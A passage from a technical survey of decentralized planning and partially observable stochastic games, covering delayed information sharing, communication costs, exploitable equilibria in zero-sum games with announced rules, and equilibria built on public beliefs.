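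This can't remove the worst-case difficulty, because the problem is still NEXP-complete. A rule that is best for one candidate plan may be poor for another, and the planner may have to try a vast number of plans. Like the person-by-person approach, the algorithm can also get stuck at a policy that no change to a single agent's rule improves. To escape, it explores at random and sometimes accepts a worse policy.

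In tests with a one-hour limit, the sequential planner matched or beat a version that chose all rules at once. On a two-agent box-pushing problem with 100 stages, it reached a value of 2,366, compared with 1,895 for the simultaneous version. With seven recycling robots, the simultaneous version ran out of time even for two stages, while the sequential one found a policy with a value of 185.5 for ten stages. These values are the best of three runs. The published tables don't include run times, so they don't show how much faster the sequential planner is.

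The algorithm's policies are not always optimal either. In the five-agent tiger problem, Peralez and colleagues report a value of 3.84 for four stages and −5.43 for eight. If the two doors are interchangeable, as they are in the standard tiger problem, the agents could earn at least 7.68 over eight stages by following the four-stage policy, forgetting what they heard, and then following either the same policy or its mirror image. The algorithm is guaranteed to approach the optimum eventually, but an hour was evidently too short here.

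### Delayed sharing

With a delay of $d$ stages, every agent knows what all of them observed and did up to $d$ stages ago. Charalambous and Stavrou, in *Simplified Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs with Delayed Sharing Information Patterns*, define what stays private as an agent's last $d$ observations and last $d-1$ actions. An agent that doesn't randomise can reconstruct its own actions, so only the observations count. For an agent with two actions and a binary signal at every stage, the number of rules is:

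| Delay in stages | Private histories | Rules per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |

The number of rules to choose from grows very quickly with the delay but doesn't depend on the length of the game. Agents with a short delay can therefore plan over many stages without this number growing.

Zhang and colleagues apply this to two defenders of a computer network. Each receives alerts about part of the network and decides whether to block the attacks it can. A shared database holds all past alerts and actions but updates late, so a defender's private information is its last action and its newest alert. Each defender therefore has four possible private histories and 16 possible rules, which makes 256 joint rules at every stage.

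Each defender runs its own copy of the planner, which estimates the value of joint rules by simulation. The defenders start their random number generators from the same seed, because otherwise the two copies would normally produce different estimates and might choose different rules. In a test on a small network, the average cost fell as the number of simulations rose.

Delay also makes it harder to summarise the public history. In 1971, Witsenhausen asserted that a belief about the state at the time of the latest shared data could replace all the information the agents share. Each agent would act on this belief and its own recent private data. According to Charalambous and Stavrou, the assertion is correct for a delay of one stage, but Varaiya and Walrand found a counterexample with a delay of two.

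The problem arises in the unseen valve example when the delay is two stages. Agent 2 doesn't yet know whether agent 1 opened the valve at the last stage, so it has to rely on agent 1's rule, which the belief about the state two stages ago doesn't include. With a delay of one stage, all past actions are public by the time anyone acts, so the old rules no longer matter.

In 2011, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis corrected the result so that it holds for all delays. Their version uses a belief about the current situation and everything the agents have not yet shared. The coordinator theorem of Nayyar and colleagues includes delayed sharing as a special case and gives a simpler version of that belief. Longer delays enlarge the planner's state, because the number of possible unshared histories grows exponentially with the delay.

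Charalambous and Stavrou instead give each agent its own dynamic programme. Each agent keeps a belief about the state and the others' unshared data. This belief doesn't depend on the agent's own past rules, but it does depend on everyone else's, which have to be held fixed. As with the person-by-person approach, the solution may therefore fall short of the team's best.

### Knowing what those who affect you knew

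Partial nesting, a condition Ho and Chu introduced in 1972, explains why a one-stage delay is special. Information is partially nested if, whenever one agent's action can affect what another observes, the second agent knows everything the first knew when it acted. The second agent can then work out the first one's action from the rule they agreed on. The first agent has no reason to signal through its action, because the second already knows anything the signal could convey.

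A one-stage delay satisfies this condition because an action can't affect observations until the next stage, and by then everyone has received the information behind it. With a two-stage delay, an action can affect a partner's observation before the partner receives that information. If the agents' actions don't affect anyone's observations, even a long delay satisfies the condition.

In the rescue example, one rescuer moves first in full view of the other. If the second rescuer sees which door the first chooses but doesn't know the first's signal, the information isn't nested, and the choice of door conveys information about that signal. If the first rescuer also announces its signal, the information is nested and the choice of door reveals nothing further.

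Partial nesting is most useful in linear-quadratic-Gaussian problems, which have linear dynamics, quadratic costs and normally distributed noise. Nayyar and colleagues point out that when such a problem is partially nested, some affine strategy is optimal for the whole team. An affine strategy sets each action to a weighted sum of the agent's observations plus a constant, so the planner only has to find the weights and constants. Without partial nesting, a nonlinear strategy can beat every affine one, as Witsenhausen showed in 1968 with a problem that has just two decisions.

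In games with finitely many actions, partial nesting removes signalling but does not change the exponent. The original rescue problem is partially nested because neither rescuer's action affects what the other observes, but the planner must still compare 16 pairs of rules. The single-stage problem that is NP-hard in general is partially nested for the same reason.

### When limited sharing makes planning tractable

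Liu and Zhang combine limited sharing with a condition on the quality of the observations. For any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$ about the state, let $P_b$ and $P_{b'}$ be the distributions of the agents' pooled observations that they imply. The condition requires a constant $\kappa > 0$ such that

$$\lVert P_b - P_{b'} \rVert_1 \ge \kappa\, \lVert b - b' \rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences. If two beliefs differ, the observations they predict must differ by a comparable amount. For the rescuers $\kappa$ is 0.6, and it is 0.6 for a single signal too. Pooling two equally accurate signals doesn't raise it, just as the second signal didn't raise the score.

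The other requirement is one of several sharing arrangements. In each of them, the planner's belief about the state and the private histories doesn't depend on past rules:

- The agents disclose everything at once, or with a delay of one stage.
- Agent 1 discloses its observations at once, agent 2 discloses its own one stage late, and both see all past actions.
- Agent 1 discloses its observations at once and is the only one whose actions affect the state, while agent 2's observations arrive after a longer fixed delay.
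- Nobody's actions affect the state, and all observations arrive after a fixed delay.

Liu and Zhang prove that, under both conditions, computing an approximate equilibrium of a team or zero-sum game takes quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the exponent grows only with logarithms of the problem's size. Informative observations make old evidence matter less, so the planner can keep just the recent part of the public history. The sharing keeps the private histories short. If either condition is missing, the problem is PSPACE-hard in general. For example, full disclosure of uninformative observations still leaves a hard single-agent problem.

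Agents who don't know the model can learn an approximate equilibrium from experience. With probability at least $1-\delta$ they succeed within a time and a number of samples of the form

$$(AO)^{C \kappa^{-4} \log \frac{SHO}{\kappa \epsilon}} \log \frac{1}{\delta},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $H$ the number of stages, $\epsilon$ the permitted error and $C$ a constant. The factor $\kappa^{-4}$ is about 8 for the rescuers, but it would be 10,000 if $\kappa$ were 0.1. For noisy observations the guarantee is therefore mostly of theoretical interest.

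For a team, an equilibrium is easier to find than the best joint policy. One agent can find a best response by picking an action for each private history separately. If the agents take turns and switch only when the gain is large enough, the shared payoff rises with each switch and they soon have to stop. Finding the best combination of everyone's policies is harder because the computation can grow exponentially with the number of private histories.

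For that harder goal, Liu and Zhang require more structure. Full disclosure and the one-way arrangement with a one-stage return delay already have it, because one agent knows everything the other knows. The two arrangements with longer delays also require a reward that is a sum of terms, one for each agent's action. A symmetric one-stage delay requires the whole problem to split into separate parts, each with its own state, observations and rewards.

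Requiring additive rewards is a severe restriction because it removes most of the need to coordinate. The rescuers' score is additive only if $p = 0$. Each rescuer then contributes 5 for the right door and −5 for the wrong one, so neither has to consider where the other goes.

### Paying to communicate

If each message reduces their reward, the agents may prefer to choose when to communicate instead of fixing the sharing arrangement in advance. Suppose $p = -20$ and the pair loses $c$ in reward whenever the first rescuer sends its signal. If it always sends the signal, the pair's expected reward is $6 - c$. If it sends a message only when it hears "right", the second rescuer can infer from silence that it heard "left". The first rescuer then sends a message half the time, so the expected reward rises to $6 - c/2$, which is better than never sending one if $c < 12$. This works only if the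 second rescuer can be sure that silence doesn't mean a message was lost.

*Optimal communication and control strategies in a multi-agent MDP problem* (Sudhakara, Kartik and colleagues, 2021) studies this choice over many stages. Each of two agents has a local state that only it sees, and the two states evolve independently. At every stage, the agents first decide whether to communicate. If either chooses to, both reveal their current local states and the team incurs a fixed penalty. The agents then choose their actions.

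At each stage, the planner chooses one set of rules that maps local states to the decision to communicate and another that maps them to actions. If nobody communicates, it updates its belief to reflect that neither agent's state led to communication under the rules. Sudhakara and colleagues prove that the agents can ignore their past local states and actions, which keeps the private histories from growing. The number of rules is still exponential in the number of local states.

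In their experiment, two defenders each guard a system that comes under attack with probability 0.3 per stage. A defended system recovers with probability 0.6, and an undefended one never does. Each stage costs 20 if at least one system is under attack, and another 150 if both defenders act at once. They therefore need to take turns, and it helps to know whose system is under attack. The total discounted costs were:

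| Price of an exchange | Best plan | Never communicate | Always communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105.86 | 120.42 | 105.86 |
| 1 | 108.45 | 120.42 | 116.12 |
| 2 | 111.05 | 120.42 | 126.37 |
| 4 | 116.24 | 120.42 | 146.89 |
| 8 | 120.42 | 120.42 | 187.96 |

Free communication lowers the defenders' cost by about 12%. Up to a price of 4, each unit of price adds about 2.6 to the cost of the best plan and about 10.3 to the cost of always communicating. These two increases equal the discounted number of exchanges under each plan, so the defenders can get the full benefit of communication with about a quarter of the exchanges. At a price of 8, their best plan is to stay silent.

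## Opposed interests: why the planner's equilibria can fail in the original game

The planner's recursion gives the correct value of a zero-sum game, but its state contains every player's past decision rules, which opponents have no reason to share. The policies it returns may therefore depend on rules the players never see.

### Rock-paper-scissors with a doubled stake

Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, change rock-paper-scissors so that the winner takes 2 points instead of 1 whenever either player chooses scissors. Player 1 chooses first, and player 2 then chooses without seeing what player 1 did. Player 1 receives:

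| | Player 2: rock | Player 2: paper | Player 2: scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: rock** | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| **Player 1: paper** | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| **Player 1: scissors** | −2 | 2 | 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose rock with probability 0.4, paper with probability 0.4 and scissors with probability 0.2. Every choice earns 0 on average against this mix.

The look-ahead search that works in chess can't find player 1's equilibrium mix. The search would value each of player 1's three choices at its equilibrium payoff, which is 0, so every mix would look equally good. But in this game, a choice's value depends on how often player 1 makes it. The planner avoids this problem by keeping player 1's rule in its state.

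Let $r$, $p$ and $s$ be the probabilities that player 1's rule gives to rock, paper and scissors. Player 1 expects $p - 2s$ if player 2 replies with rock, $2s - r$ if the reply is paper, and $2r - 2p$ if it is scissors. Working backwards, the planner assumes that player 2 gives the best reply to the rule, so the rule is worth

$$W(r,p,s) = \min(p - 2s,\; 2s - r,\; 2r - 2p).$$

With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the weighted average of the three terms is 0 for every rule. The smallest term therefore can't be positive, and it is 0 only when all three terms are 0, which happens only at the equilibrium mix. The planner finds the right value and the right rule for player 1.

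The planner doesn't find the right rule for player 2. Every reply to player 1's equilibrium mix earns 0, so the planner may return pure scissors. This reply is part of an equilibrium in the planner's game, as long as player 2 would also give the best reply to any other rule player 1 chose. Player 1 can't profit there by switching to rock, because player 2 would see the new rule and switch to paper. In the original game, player 2 can't see the switch, so player 1 can play rock and win 2 every time. Pure scissors therefore has an exploitability of 2, the most that anyone can lose.

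Tie-breaking conventions from leader-follower games don't help. They rank the follower's best replies by the leader's payoff, but in a zero-sum game all of those replies give the leader the same payoff.

### Both players' policies can fail

In rock-paper-scissors, only player 2 is at risk, because player 1 never acts after seeing a rule. In longer games, both players may act after seeing one. *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* proves that an equilibrium of the game with announced rules can correspond to policies that are as exploitable as possible in the original game.

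The proof uses a version of matching pennies. Red first decides in secret whether to rig the game. Blue then either opts out, which gives both players 0, or chooses heads or tails. If Blue stays in and the game is rigged, Red wins 1. If the game is fair, Red also chooses a side, without seeing Blue's choice. Blue wins 1 if the sides match, and Red wins 1 if they differ.

In every equilibrium of the original game, Blue always opts out. But if the players announce their rules, there is an equilibrium in which Red keeps the game fair, Blue chooses heads or tails with equal probability, and Red then always chooses heads. Red doesn't rig the game, because Blue would hear of it and opt out. Blue doesn't favour heads or tails, because Red would hear of it and choose the other.

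Neither threat works in the original game. A Red player who always rigs the game wins 1 every time against this Blue policy, and a Blue player who always chooses heads wins 1 every time against this Red policy. Both policies lose the maximum against these opponents, even though the planner's value of 0 is correct.

### Announcing a policy is different from disclosing observations

Full disclosure covers observations and past actions, whereas announcing a policy reveals only how likely each action is after each private history. In the altered rock-paper-scissors, these two kinds of disclosure have very different effects:

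| What player 2 learns before choosing | Value to player 1 | What player 2 does in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | Mixes 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
| Player 1's rule | 0 | Anything, if the rule is the equilibrium mix |
| Player 1's action | −1 | Plays whatever beats that action |

If player 2 learns the action, player 1's best choice is rock, which loses only 1. Disclosing the action changes the value of the game, but the recursion then contains no hidden rules for a player to react to.

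Announcing the rule leaves the value at 0, as it did in matching pennies, but adds equilibria whose policies are unsafe when nobody announces anything.

### When the two games really are equivalent

Brown and colleagues describe a card game in which each player privately receives one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a second version, the players can't see their own cards. A player acts by announcing 156 probabilities, one for each action with each possible card, and a referee who sees the cards draws the action using the probabilities for the card that player holds. Everyone can then track the probability that each player holds each card. Brown and colleagues call the two games "strategically identical", assuming the players' policies are common knowledge.

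The games have the same value, and they are identical in every respect if "common knowledge" includes any change of policy. That is a strong assumption, because in an ordinary card game the opponent knows at most which policy to expect. To test for an equilibrium, we check what a player could gain by departing from the expected policy while the other player carries on as before. In the referee's version, however, everyone hears of the departure before responding.

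Brown and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that an adversary would eventually work out an agent's policy from repeated play. This is a good reason to want a safe policy, and it counts against accepting just any best reply, because an adversary who works out that player 2 always chooses scissors will play rock.

The ReBeL algorithm converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games and beat a top professional at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It searches with an iterative equilibrium-finding method that runs on the original form of the game, rather than simply taking a best reply from the referee's version. *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* lists the drawbacks: ReBeL must use as many search iterations in play as in training, and it must follow the policy from each search to the end of the part of the game it searched.

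Cunha and colleagues argue that equilibria carry over because payoffs are equal. This is sound for the policies they define, which use only public observations and private histories. But when the planner solves the game by dynamic programming, it finds a separate solution for every state, including states that differ only in the opponent's past rules. The resulting policies depend on those rules, so the argument doesn't cover them. Cunha and colleagues also extend the argument to subgame-perfect equilibria, which must remain equilibria from every point where a new game could begin. The altered rock-paper-scissors has no such point after the start, while the planner's version has one for every rule that player 1 might choose.

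Garrido-Merchán makes a similar inference by asking whether a reduction preserves "the value of a strategy profile and therefore the set of solutions".

### Keeping the policies behind the values

The calculation that fails to give player 2 a safe rule in rock-paper-scissors contains everything needed to find one. Player 1's problem is a linear programme: choose $r$, $p$, $s$ and the largest $v$ such that

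$$v \le p - 2s, \qquad v \le 2s - r, \qquad v \le 2r - 2p.$$

Each constraint comes from one of player 2's replies. Every linear programme has a dual, which assigns a weight to each constraint. Here the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which are the probabilities in player 2's equilibrium rule. To recover this rule, the planner only has to record which reply produced each constraint and mix the replies by weight, instead of picking a single reply that is optimal at the solution.

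Delage and co-authors published a solver in 2023 that keeps similar records. Escudie and colleagues explained in 2024 that it stores partial policies alongside its values and ensures that those policies achieve the values. Players can then carry out the result without seeing the planner's state. The 2025 paper by Escudie and colleagues dismisses this bookkeeping as ad hoc, but it produces a near-equilibrium of the original game.

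Its main weakness is the amount of computation it needs. Choosing one rule can require a constraint for every deterministic rule the opponent might use. Delage and co-authors reduce the number of constraints by including only rules that the solver has already encountered. Even so, on a zero-sum version of the tiger problem, their solver took 500 seconds for three stages and ran out of time on four.

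### Making the right reply unique

*Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* removes the ties that cause the problem by giving each player a small bonus for randomising. The bonus is a constant $\alpha$ times the entropy of the player's rule, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. For any positive $\alpha$, the game has exactly one equilibrium from every point where the planner might start. The equilibrium of the game with announced rules then matches the equilibrium of the original game with the same bonus.

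The proof works forwards through the game. The first rule in any equilibrium of the announced game must also belong to an equilibrium of the original game. Because equilibria are unique, the continuation that the planner computes after that rule must match the rest of the original equilibrium. The same argument then applies to each later rule in turn. Without uniqueness, the planner could switch at any stage to a continuation that has the right value but isn't safe.

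With $\alpha = 0.1$, both players in the altered rock-paper-scissors choose rock, paper and scissors with probabilities of about 0.413, 0.386 and 0.201. Player 1's slight preference for rock makes scissors a slightly worse reply, so player 2 has just enough reason to choose it less often. The exploitability of either rule is about 0.017, compared with 2 for pure scissors.

The paper also proves a general bound. With the entropy bonus, the exploitability is at most

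$$\alpha T \log k,$$

where $T$ is the number of stages and $k$ the number of actions. For this game the bound is $0.1 \times 2 \times \log 3 \approx 0.22$, so it is quite loose, but reducing $\alpha$ makes it as small as desired.

In 2025 Escudie and colleagues objected that these policies may still be highly exploitable in the original game, and that they are not guaranteed to give the correct value or an exact equilibrium. The first objection fails because of the bound. A large $\alpha$ can produce a poor policy, but whoever solves the game chooses $\alpha$. The second objection is strictly correct, since the policies are not exact equilibria for any positive $\alpha$. But it is a weak reason to prefer the method Escudie and colleagues propose, because their solver is also approximate.

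In practice, a very small bonus may make the equilibrium hard to compute. Guaranteeing an exploitability of 0.01 over ten stages with three actions requires an $\alpha$ of about 0.0009. One way around this is to start with a larger bonus and reduce it gradually. In an experiment on the altered rock-paper-scissors, this brought exploitability in the original game down towards zero, while learning without a bonus solved only the announced game and left the second player exploitable. The paper's only other experiment is on Kuhn poker, which is also tiny, so how well the method works on large games remains untested there.

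### Tracking only one's own rules

The 2025 reduction by Escudie and colleagues hides the opponent's rules from each player. A player's state is the set of all occupancy states consistent with its own past rules and any rules the opponent might have used. The player chooses its next rule using only this set. In rock-paper-scissors, player 2's set contains a state for every mix that player 1 could have used. Player 2 therefore needs a rule that does well against all of them, and only the equilibrium mix does.

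The reduction passes the tests of value, equilibrium and information almost by definition. A player's next state depends only on its current state and the rule it chooses, so its policy in the reduced game always produces the same sequence of rules. That sequence is one complete policy in the original game, and the proof that the reduction is lossless relies on this translation.

As a reduction, the player's recursion does little more than restate the choice of a whole strategy, because the player chooses its strategy one stage at a time but learns nothing between stages that could change the choice. Written out in full, the recursion is the maximum over all the player's policies of the minimum over all the opponent's policies, which is the definition of the game's value.

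What the paper adds is a more practical way to compute the answer. For player 1, the value of a set $X$ at stage $t$ is

$$V_1(X) = \min_{x \in X}\big[g(x) + \gamma^t V(x)\big],$$

where $g(x)$ is the expected reward so far and $V(x)$ is the planner's value from the occupancy state $x$ onwards. A solver can therefore get its values from the planner's recursion, while judging player 1's policy against everything the opponent might do. Escudie and colleagues use point-based value iteration, which computes values at a sample of occupancy states and extends them to others. Their linear programme needs constraints only for the value functions it has stored, so it doesn't have to list all the opponent's rules.

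They also bound the exploitability of the resulting policy in terms of $\delta$, the largest distance between a distribution that could arise and the nearest one in the sample. With five stages, rewards between −1 and 1, and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is about $46\delta$. Guaranteeing an exploitability of at most 0.1 would require an extremely dense sample, because $\delta$ would have to be at most about 0.002, while two distributions can be up to 2 apart.

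Escudie and colleagues tested three variants of their solver against the 2023 solver and CFR+, which improves policies directly by tracking how much each player regrets its past choices. Their table doesn't quite support their claim that at least one variant always significantly outperforms both. On four-stage matching pennies, the 2023 solver, CFR+ and the best variant all had an exploitability of 0.01. In one four-stage pursuit game, the 2023 solver and CFR+ failed to finish, while the three variants had exploitabilities of 95, 9 and 6. The paper gives no exploitability for the variants on ten-stage games, so their values at that horizon are little evidence of whether the policies are safe.

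### Faster solvers

*An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (February 2026) speeds up the planner's calculation by choosing one player's rule and then the other's. The first step adds player 1's action to the occupancy state, as if player 1 had committed to a rule. The second step finds player 2's reply. Each step solves a different type of linear programme, and together these usually take less computation than the single large programme of the 2025 method.

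The players still move at the same time, but the two-step calculation follows the same order as the game with announced rules, so player 2's reply may not be safe to use. To avoid this problem, the paper takes only the values from the calculation and extracts the players' policies with the 2025 method, in which each player tracks only its own rules.

*Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs*, from October 2026, keeps one policy for each player instead of building a value function for the whole game. It evaluates each policy against a best-responding opponent, improves the policy's rules at situations reached in simulated play, and mixes the improved rules into the old policy.

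In the method's reduced game, the opponent's choices can depend on the rules of the player whose policy is being evaluated, so the paper acknowledges that the reduction is not strictly lossless. This extra knowledge does no harm when evaluating a policy, because the worst-case opponent is by definition one who plays a best response to it. The method never gives the imaginary opponent's replies to a real player as a policy. The paper proves convergence to equilibrium if each local improvement is exact, exploration covers enough of the game, and some technical conditions hold.

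These are the results for ten-stage games, with the run time followed by the exploitability. "Point-based" refers to the 2025 method.

| Game | February test: sequential | February test: point-based | October test: policy iteration | October test: point-based | October test: CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial tiger | 287 s, 0.02 | 7,648 s, 0.05 | 824 s, 0.24 | 956 s, 0.18 | 3,901 s, 0.30 |
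| Shared radio channel | 1,377 s, 0.05 | out of time | 100 s, 0.01 | 637 s, 0.01 | 380 s, 0.02 |
| Recycling robots | 1,616 s, 0.00 | 23,798 s, 0.05 | 505 s, 0.07 | 3,232 s, 0.06 | 1,249 s, 0.15 |

The sequential method clearly improves on the 2025 method at this horizon, but not in every game. For three-stage recycling robots it took 27 seconds, compared with 5 for the 2025 method. In a seven-stage competitive tiger game it was almost four times as fast, but its exploitability was 0.08, compared with 0.06 for the 2025 method.

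Policy iteration is most useful over long horizons. It handled 100 stages of the shared radio channel in 1,920 seconds with an exploitability of 0.03, while CFR+ took 10,042 seconds and reached 0.2. The 2025 method ran out of time. For 100 stages of recycling robots, policy iteration again beat CFR+, but its exploitability was 0.68 in a game with a value of about 4.9. In the shorter tiger and recycling games, the 2025 method often found less exploitable policies.

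The two sets of results shouldn't be combined into a single ranking. The 2025 method ran out of time on the radio channel in one test and finished in 637 seconds in the other. The October paper didn't test the sequential method, and it gave CFR+ a more compact representation that groups equivalent private histories. With this representation, CFR+ can finish ten-stage tiger games, whereas a simpler version ran out of memory at seven stages in the February test. Some of CFR+'s earlier failures were therefore caused by how it stored histories rather than how it updates policies.

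### Bounds when a game has no single value

The planner's value is correct only if the original game has a value. The lower value is the most that player 1 can guarantee, and the upper value is the least that player 2 can hold player 1 to. In finite games the two are equal, so the game has a value, if each side can randomise freely and remembers what it has seen and done. In general they may differ.

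Kartik and Nayyar, in *Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, bound the two values with a dynamic programme for virtual players who choose decision rules from common information. Write $G$ for the original game and $G'$ for the game in which past rules are public. Then

$$\text{lower}(G) \le \text{lower}(G') \le \text{upper}(G') \le \text{upper}(G).$$

The outer inequalities hold because each player can ignore the announcements and use a policy from the original game. Announcing that policy does not weaken the player's guarantee, which already assumes the opponent's best response. A player can therefore guarantee in $G'$ any payoff it can guarantee in $G$. If the lower and upper values of $G$ are equal, all four numbers are equal, so the planner's value is correct for $G$.

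Suppose instead that the players in matching pennies can't randomise. Agent 1, who wants the choices to match, can guarantee a payoff of only −1, and agent 2 can't guarantee keeping that payoff below 1. If agent 1 has to announce its rule first, agent 2 always picks the other side, so the lower and upper values of the announced game are both −1. The planner's answer of −1 lies within the original game's bounds, but the original game has no value because its bounds differ.

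### Games between teams

A similar gap can appear when one side is a team, even if everybody can randomise. Suppose two teammates and an adversary each choose heads or tails. The team wins 1 if the teammates choose the same side and the adversary chooses the other, and 0 otherwise. If the teammates randomise independently, the most they can guarantee is 1/4, by each choosing heads half the time. But the adversary can't hold them below 1/2, because they could both pick whichever side the adversary chooses less often. With a shared coin toss that the adversary can't see, the team can guarantee 1/2, and the gap disappears.

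Researchers therefore usually look for a team-correlated equilibrium, in which each team randomises over joint plans. Work published in 2022 treats each team as a single player by having its members announce their rules to one another. These announcements are harmless because teammates have the same interests. They reveal no private observations, and the other team doesn't hear them.

This turns the contest into a two-player zero-sum game. If the reduction then makes the rules public to the opposing team as well, unsafe equilibria can appear, as they do between individuals. The bonus for randomising removes them here too, so a planner can compute a near-equilibrium for both teams.

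## Mixed interests: equilibria built on public information, and planning for a leader

In a team, the planner maximises the shared payoff, and in a zero-sum game it can compute the value of the game. When interests are mixed, it has neither objective. Cunha and colleagues note that no single definition of a good policy covers every problem with several agents.

### Why a planner has nothing to maximise

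A planner could maximise a weighted sum of everyone's payoffs, but the agents might not carry out its plan. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. A planner who maximises the unweighted sum tells both to cooperate, but each agent can gain 1 by defecting if the other cooperates. The only equilibrium is for both to defect. A planner would not choose that outcome under any positive weights, because mutual cooperation gives both agents more.

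Some games have several equilibria, each favouring a different agent, and a single planner would also have to choose which agent to favour. The construction therefore has to keep one decision-maker per agent.

### One virtual player per agent

*Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* replaces each agent with a virtual player that sees only the public history. The virtual player picks a decision rule for its agent to apply to its private history. All virtual players have the same information, but each maximizes only its own agent's payoff.

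The game among virtual players has the same Nash equilibria as the original. An agent's strategy specifies an action for each combination of public and private history, so for each public history it gives exactly one decision rule, which maps private histories to actions. This translation changes nobody's behaviour or payoff, and every profitable deviation in one game has a counterpart in the other. Virtual players don't see each other's rules, which avoids the problem that announced rules cause in zero-sum games.

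An equilibrium is still hard to find because the public history keeps growing. A virtual player can't simply replace that history with the occupancy state $\mu$, or public belief, because updating $\mu$ normally requires every player's past rules, and a virtual player knows only its own.

### The belief condition

The paper's solution is to assume that the public belief does not depend on the strategies. Let $g$ and $g'$ be any two sets of past rules, and let $c$ be a public history that can occur under both. The condition is

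$$\Pr(s, h \mid c, g) = \Pr(s, h \mid c, g').$$

An agent that deviates may then change which public history occurs, but it doesn't change the belief that follows from a given history. The next belief depends only on the current belief and the new public information $w_{t+1}$, so $\mu_{t+1} = F(\mu_t, w_{t+1})$.

The sharing arrangements that Liu and Zhang use all meet this condition. A game also meets it if everyone sees a global state and all past actions, and each agent has a private local state that affects current payoffs but not later states. An agent's action may reveal its local state, but that information is useless by the next stage.

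### Working backwards

Under this condition, the paper's solution concept is a common information based Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each agent's rule depends on the public history only through $\mu$. The rules must also form a Nash equilibrium of the virtual players' game from every point onwards.

The recursion solves a one-stage Bayesian game for every possible belief. In a Bayesian game, each player receives private information and then acts once. At the last stage, the payoffs are the ordinary rewards. At earlier stages, agent $i$ receives

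$$r_i(s, a) + V_{i,t+1}(F(\mu, w)),$$

where $V_{i,t+1}$ is its equilibrium payoff from the next stage onwards. Since the rules don't affect $F$, an agent can choose its best action for each private history separately, without comparing whole rules.

The paper works through a two-stage example with two states and two controllers, who each choose action 0 or 1. Controller 1 sees the state, and controller 2 receives a signal that is correct with probability 2/3. They share everything one stage later. Controller 2 incurs a loss of 1 whenever the actions differ. Controller 1 incurs a loss of 1 in state 0 if both choose action 0, and in state 1 if controller 2 chooses action 1.

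At the second stage, there is an equilibrium in which both controllers always choose action 1. Controller 2's cost is then zero, and controller 1's expected cost equals the probability of state 1. That probability is 3/5 if the first-stage actions differed. If they matched, it is 3/4 after state 0 and 1/2 after state 1.

Adding these costs to the first-stage costs gives an equilibrium in which each controller chooses the opposite of what it observed. In state 0, controller 1 expects a total cost of 0.70 from action 1 and 0.98 from action 0. In state 1, it expects 0.87 from action 0 and 0.90 from action 1. Averaged over both states, the total cost is about 0.78 for controller 1 and 0.33 for controller 2.

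Only three beliefs can arise at the second stage, so a longer version of this game would need three Bayesian games per stage after the first. In general, the number of beliefs can grow exponentially with the horizon, but the number of strategies grows doubly exponentially. The paper also proves that every finite game meeting the condition has an equilibrium of this kind if the agents can randomise.

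### When silence is a signal

*Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis, 2015) studies games where the belief condition fails. Its example is a version of the shared radio channel in which the two devices have different payoffs. Each device gains 1 when either one transmits successfully, and loses 2 when a packet arrives while its own buffer is full. A packet arrives at each device with probability 1/2 per stage. As before, transmissions are public and buffers are private.

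Suppose device 1 has a packet with probability $q$ and, if it has one, transmits with probability $\beta$. If it stays silent, the probability that it has a packet at the next stage is

$$\frac{0.5 + q(0.5 - \beta)}{1 - q\beta}.$$

With $q = 0.5$, this probability is 0.75 if device 1 never transmits and 0.5 if it transmits whenever it can. The same public history therefore gives different probabilities depending on device 1's transmission rule.

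Now suppose device 2 expects device 1 to transmit whenever it can, but device 1 secretly stays silent. Device 2 then uses a probability of 0.5 when the correct one is 0.75. To plan its deviation, device 1 may need to track both probabilities. *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* gives this as the reason its method fails without the belief condition. If one agent's strategy depends only on the public belief, the other's best response may have to depend on more than that belief.

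A team doesn't need the condition, because its members can compute the belief from their shared plan and don't have to check whether any member would gain by secretly deviating from it.

### Finding strategies and beliefs together

Ouyang and colleagues use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is a best response at every history given its beliefs, and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever that rule applies. In their model, all actions are public, each agent has a private local state, and the local states evolve independently given the actions. They look for equilibria in which each agent's strategy depends only on its current local state and a summary of the public information, mainly the public belief.

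Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos develop a similar method in *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games* (2015). Writing $x_i$ for agent $i$'s local state and $x$ for all of them together, the equilibrium rules $\delta^*$ at belief $\mu$ must satisfy

$$\delta_i^*(\cdot \mid x_i) \in \arg\max_{\delta_i(\cdot \mid x_i)} \mathbb{E}\big[ r_i(x, a) + V_{i,t+1}(F(\mu, \delta^*, a), x_i') \,\big|\, x_i \big].$$

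The belief update $F$ depends on the rules being sought, so an algorithm can't fix the beliefs first and then solve for the rules. Ouyang and colleagues compare the difficulty of each step to that of finding a perfect Bayesian equilibrium of a two-stage game.

The update uses $\delta^*$ even when agent $i$ considers a different rule, because the other agents can't see the change and will interpret agent $i$'s action as if it had followed $\delta^*$. This is why the solutions are equilibria of the original game. In the planner's version of a zero-sum game, the update would use the new rule, and the opponent would respond to it.

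### Whether such an equilibrium exists

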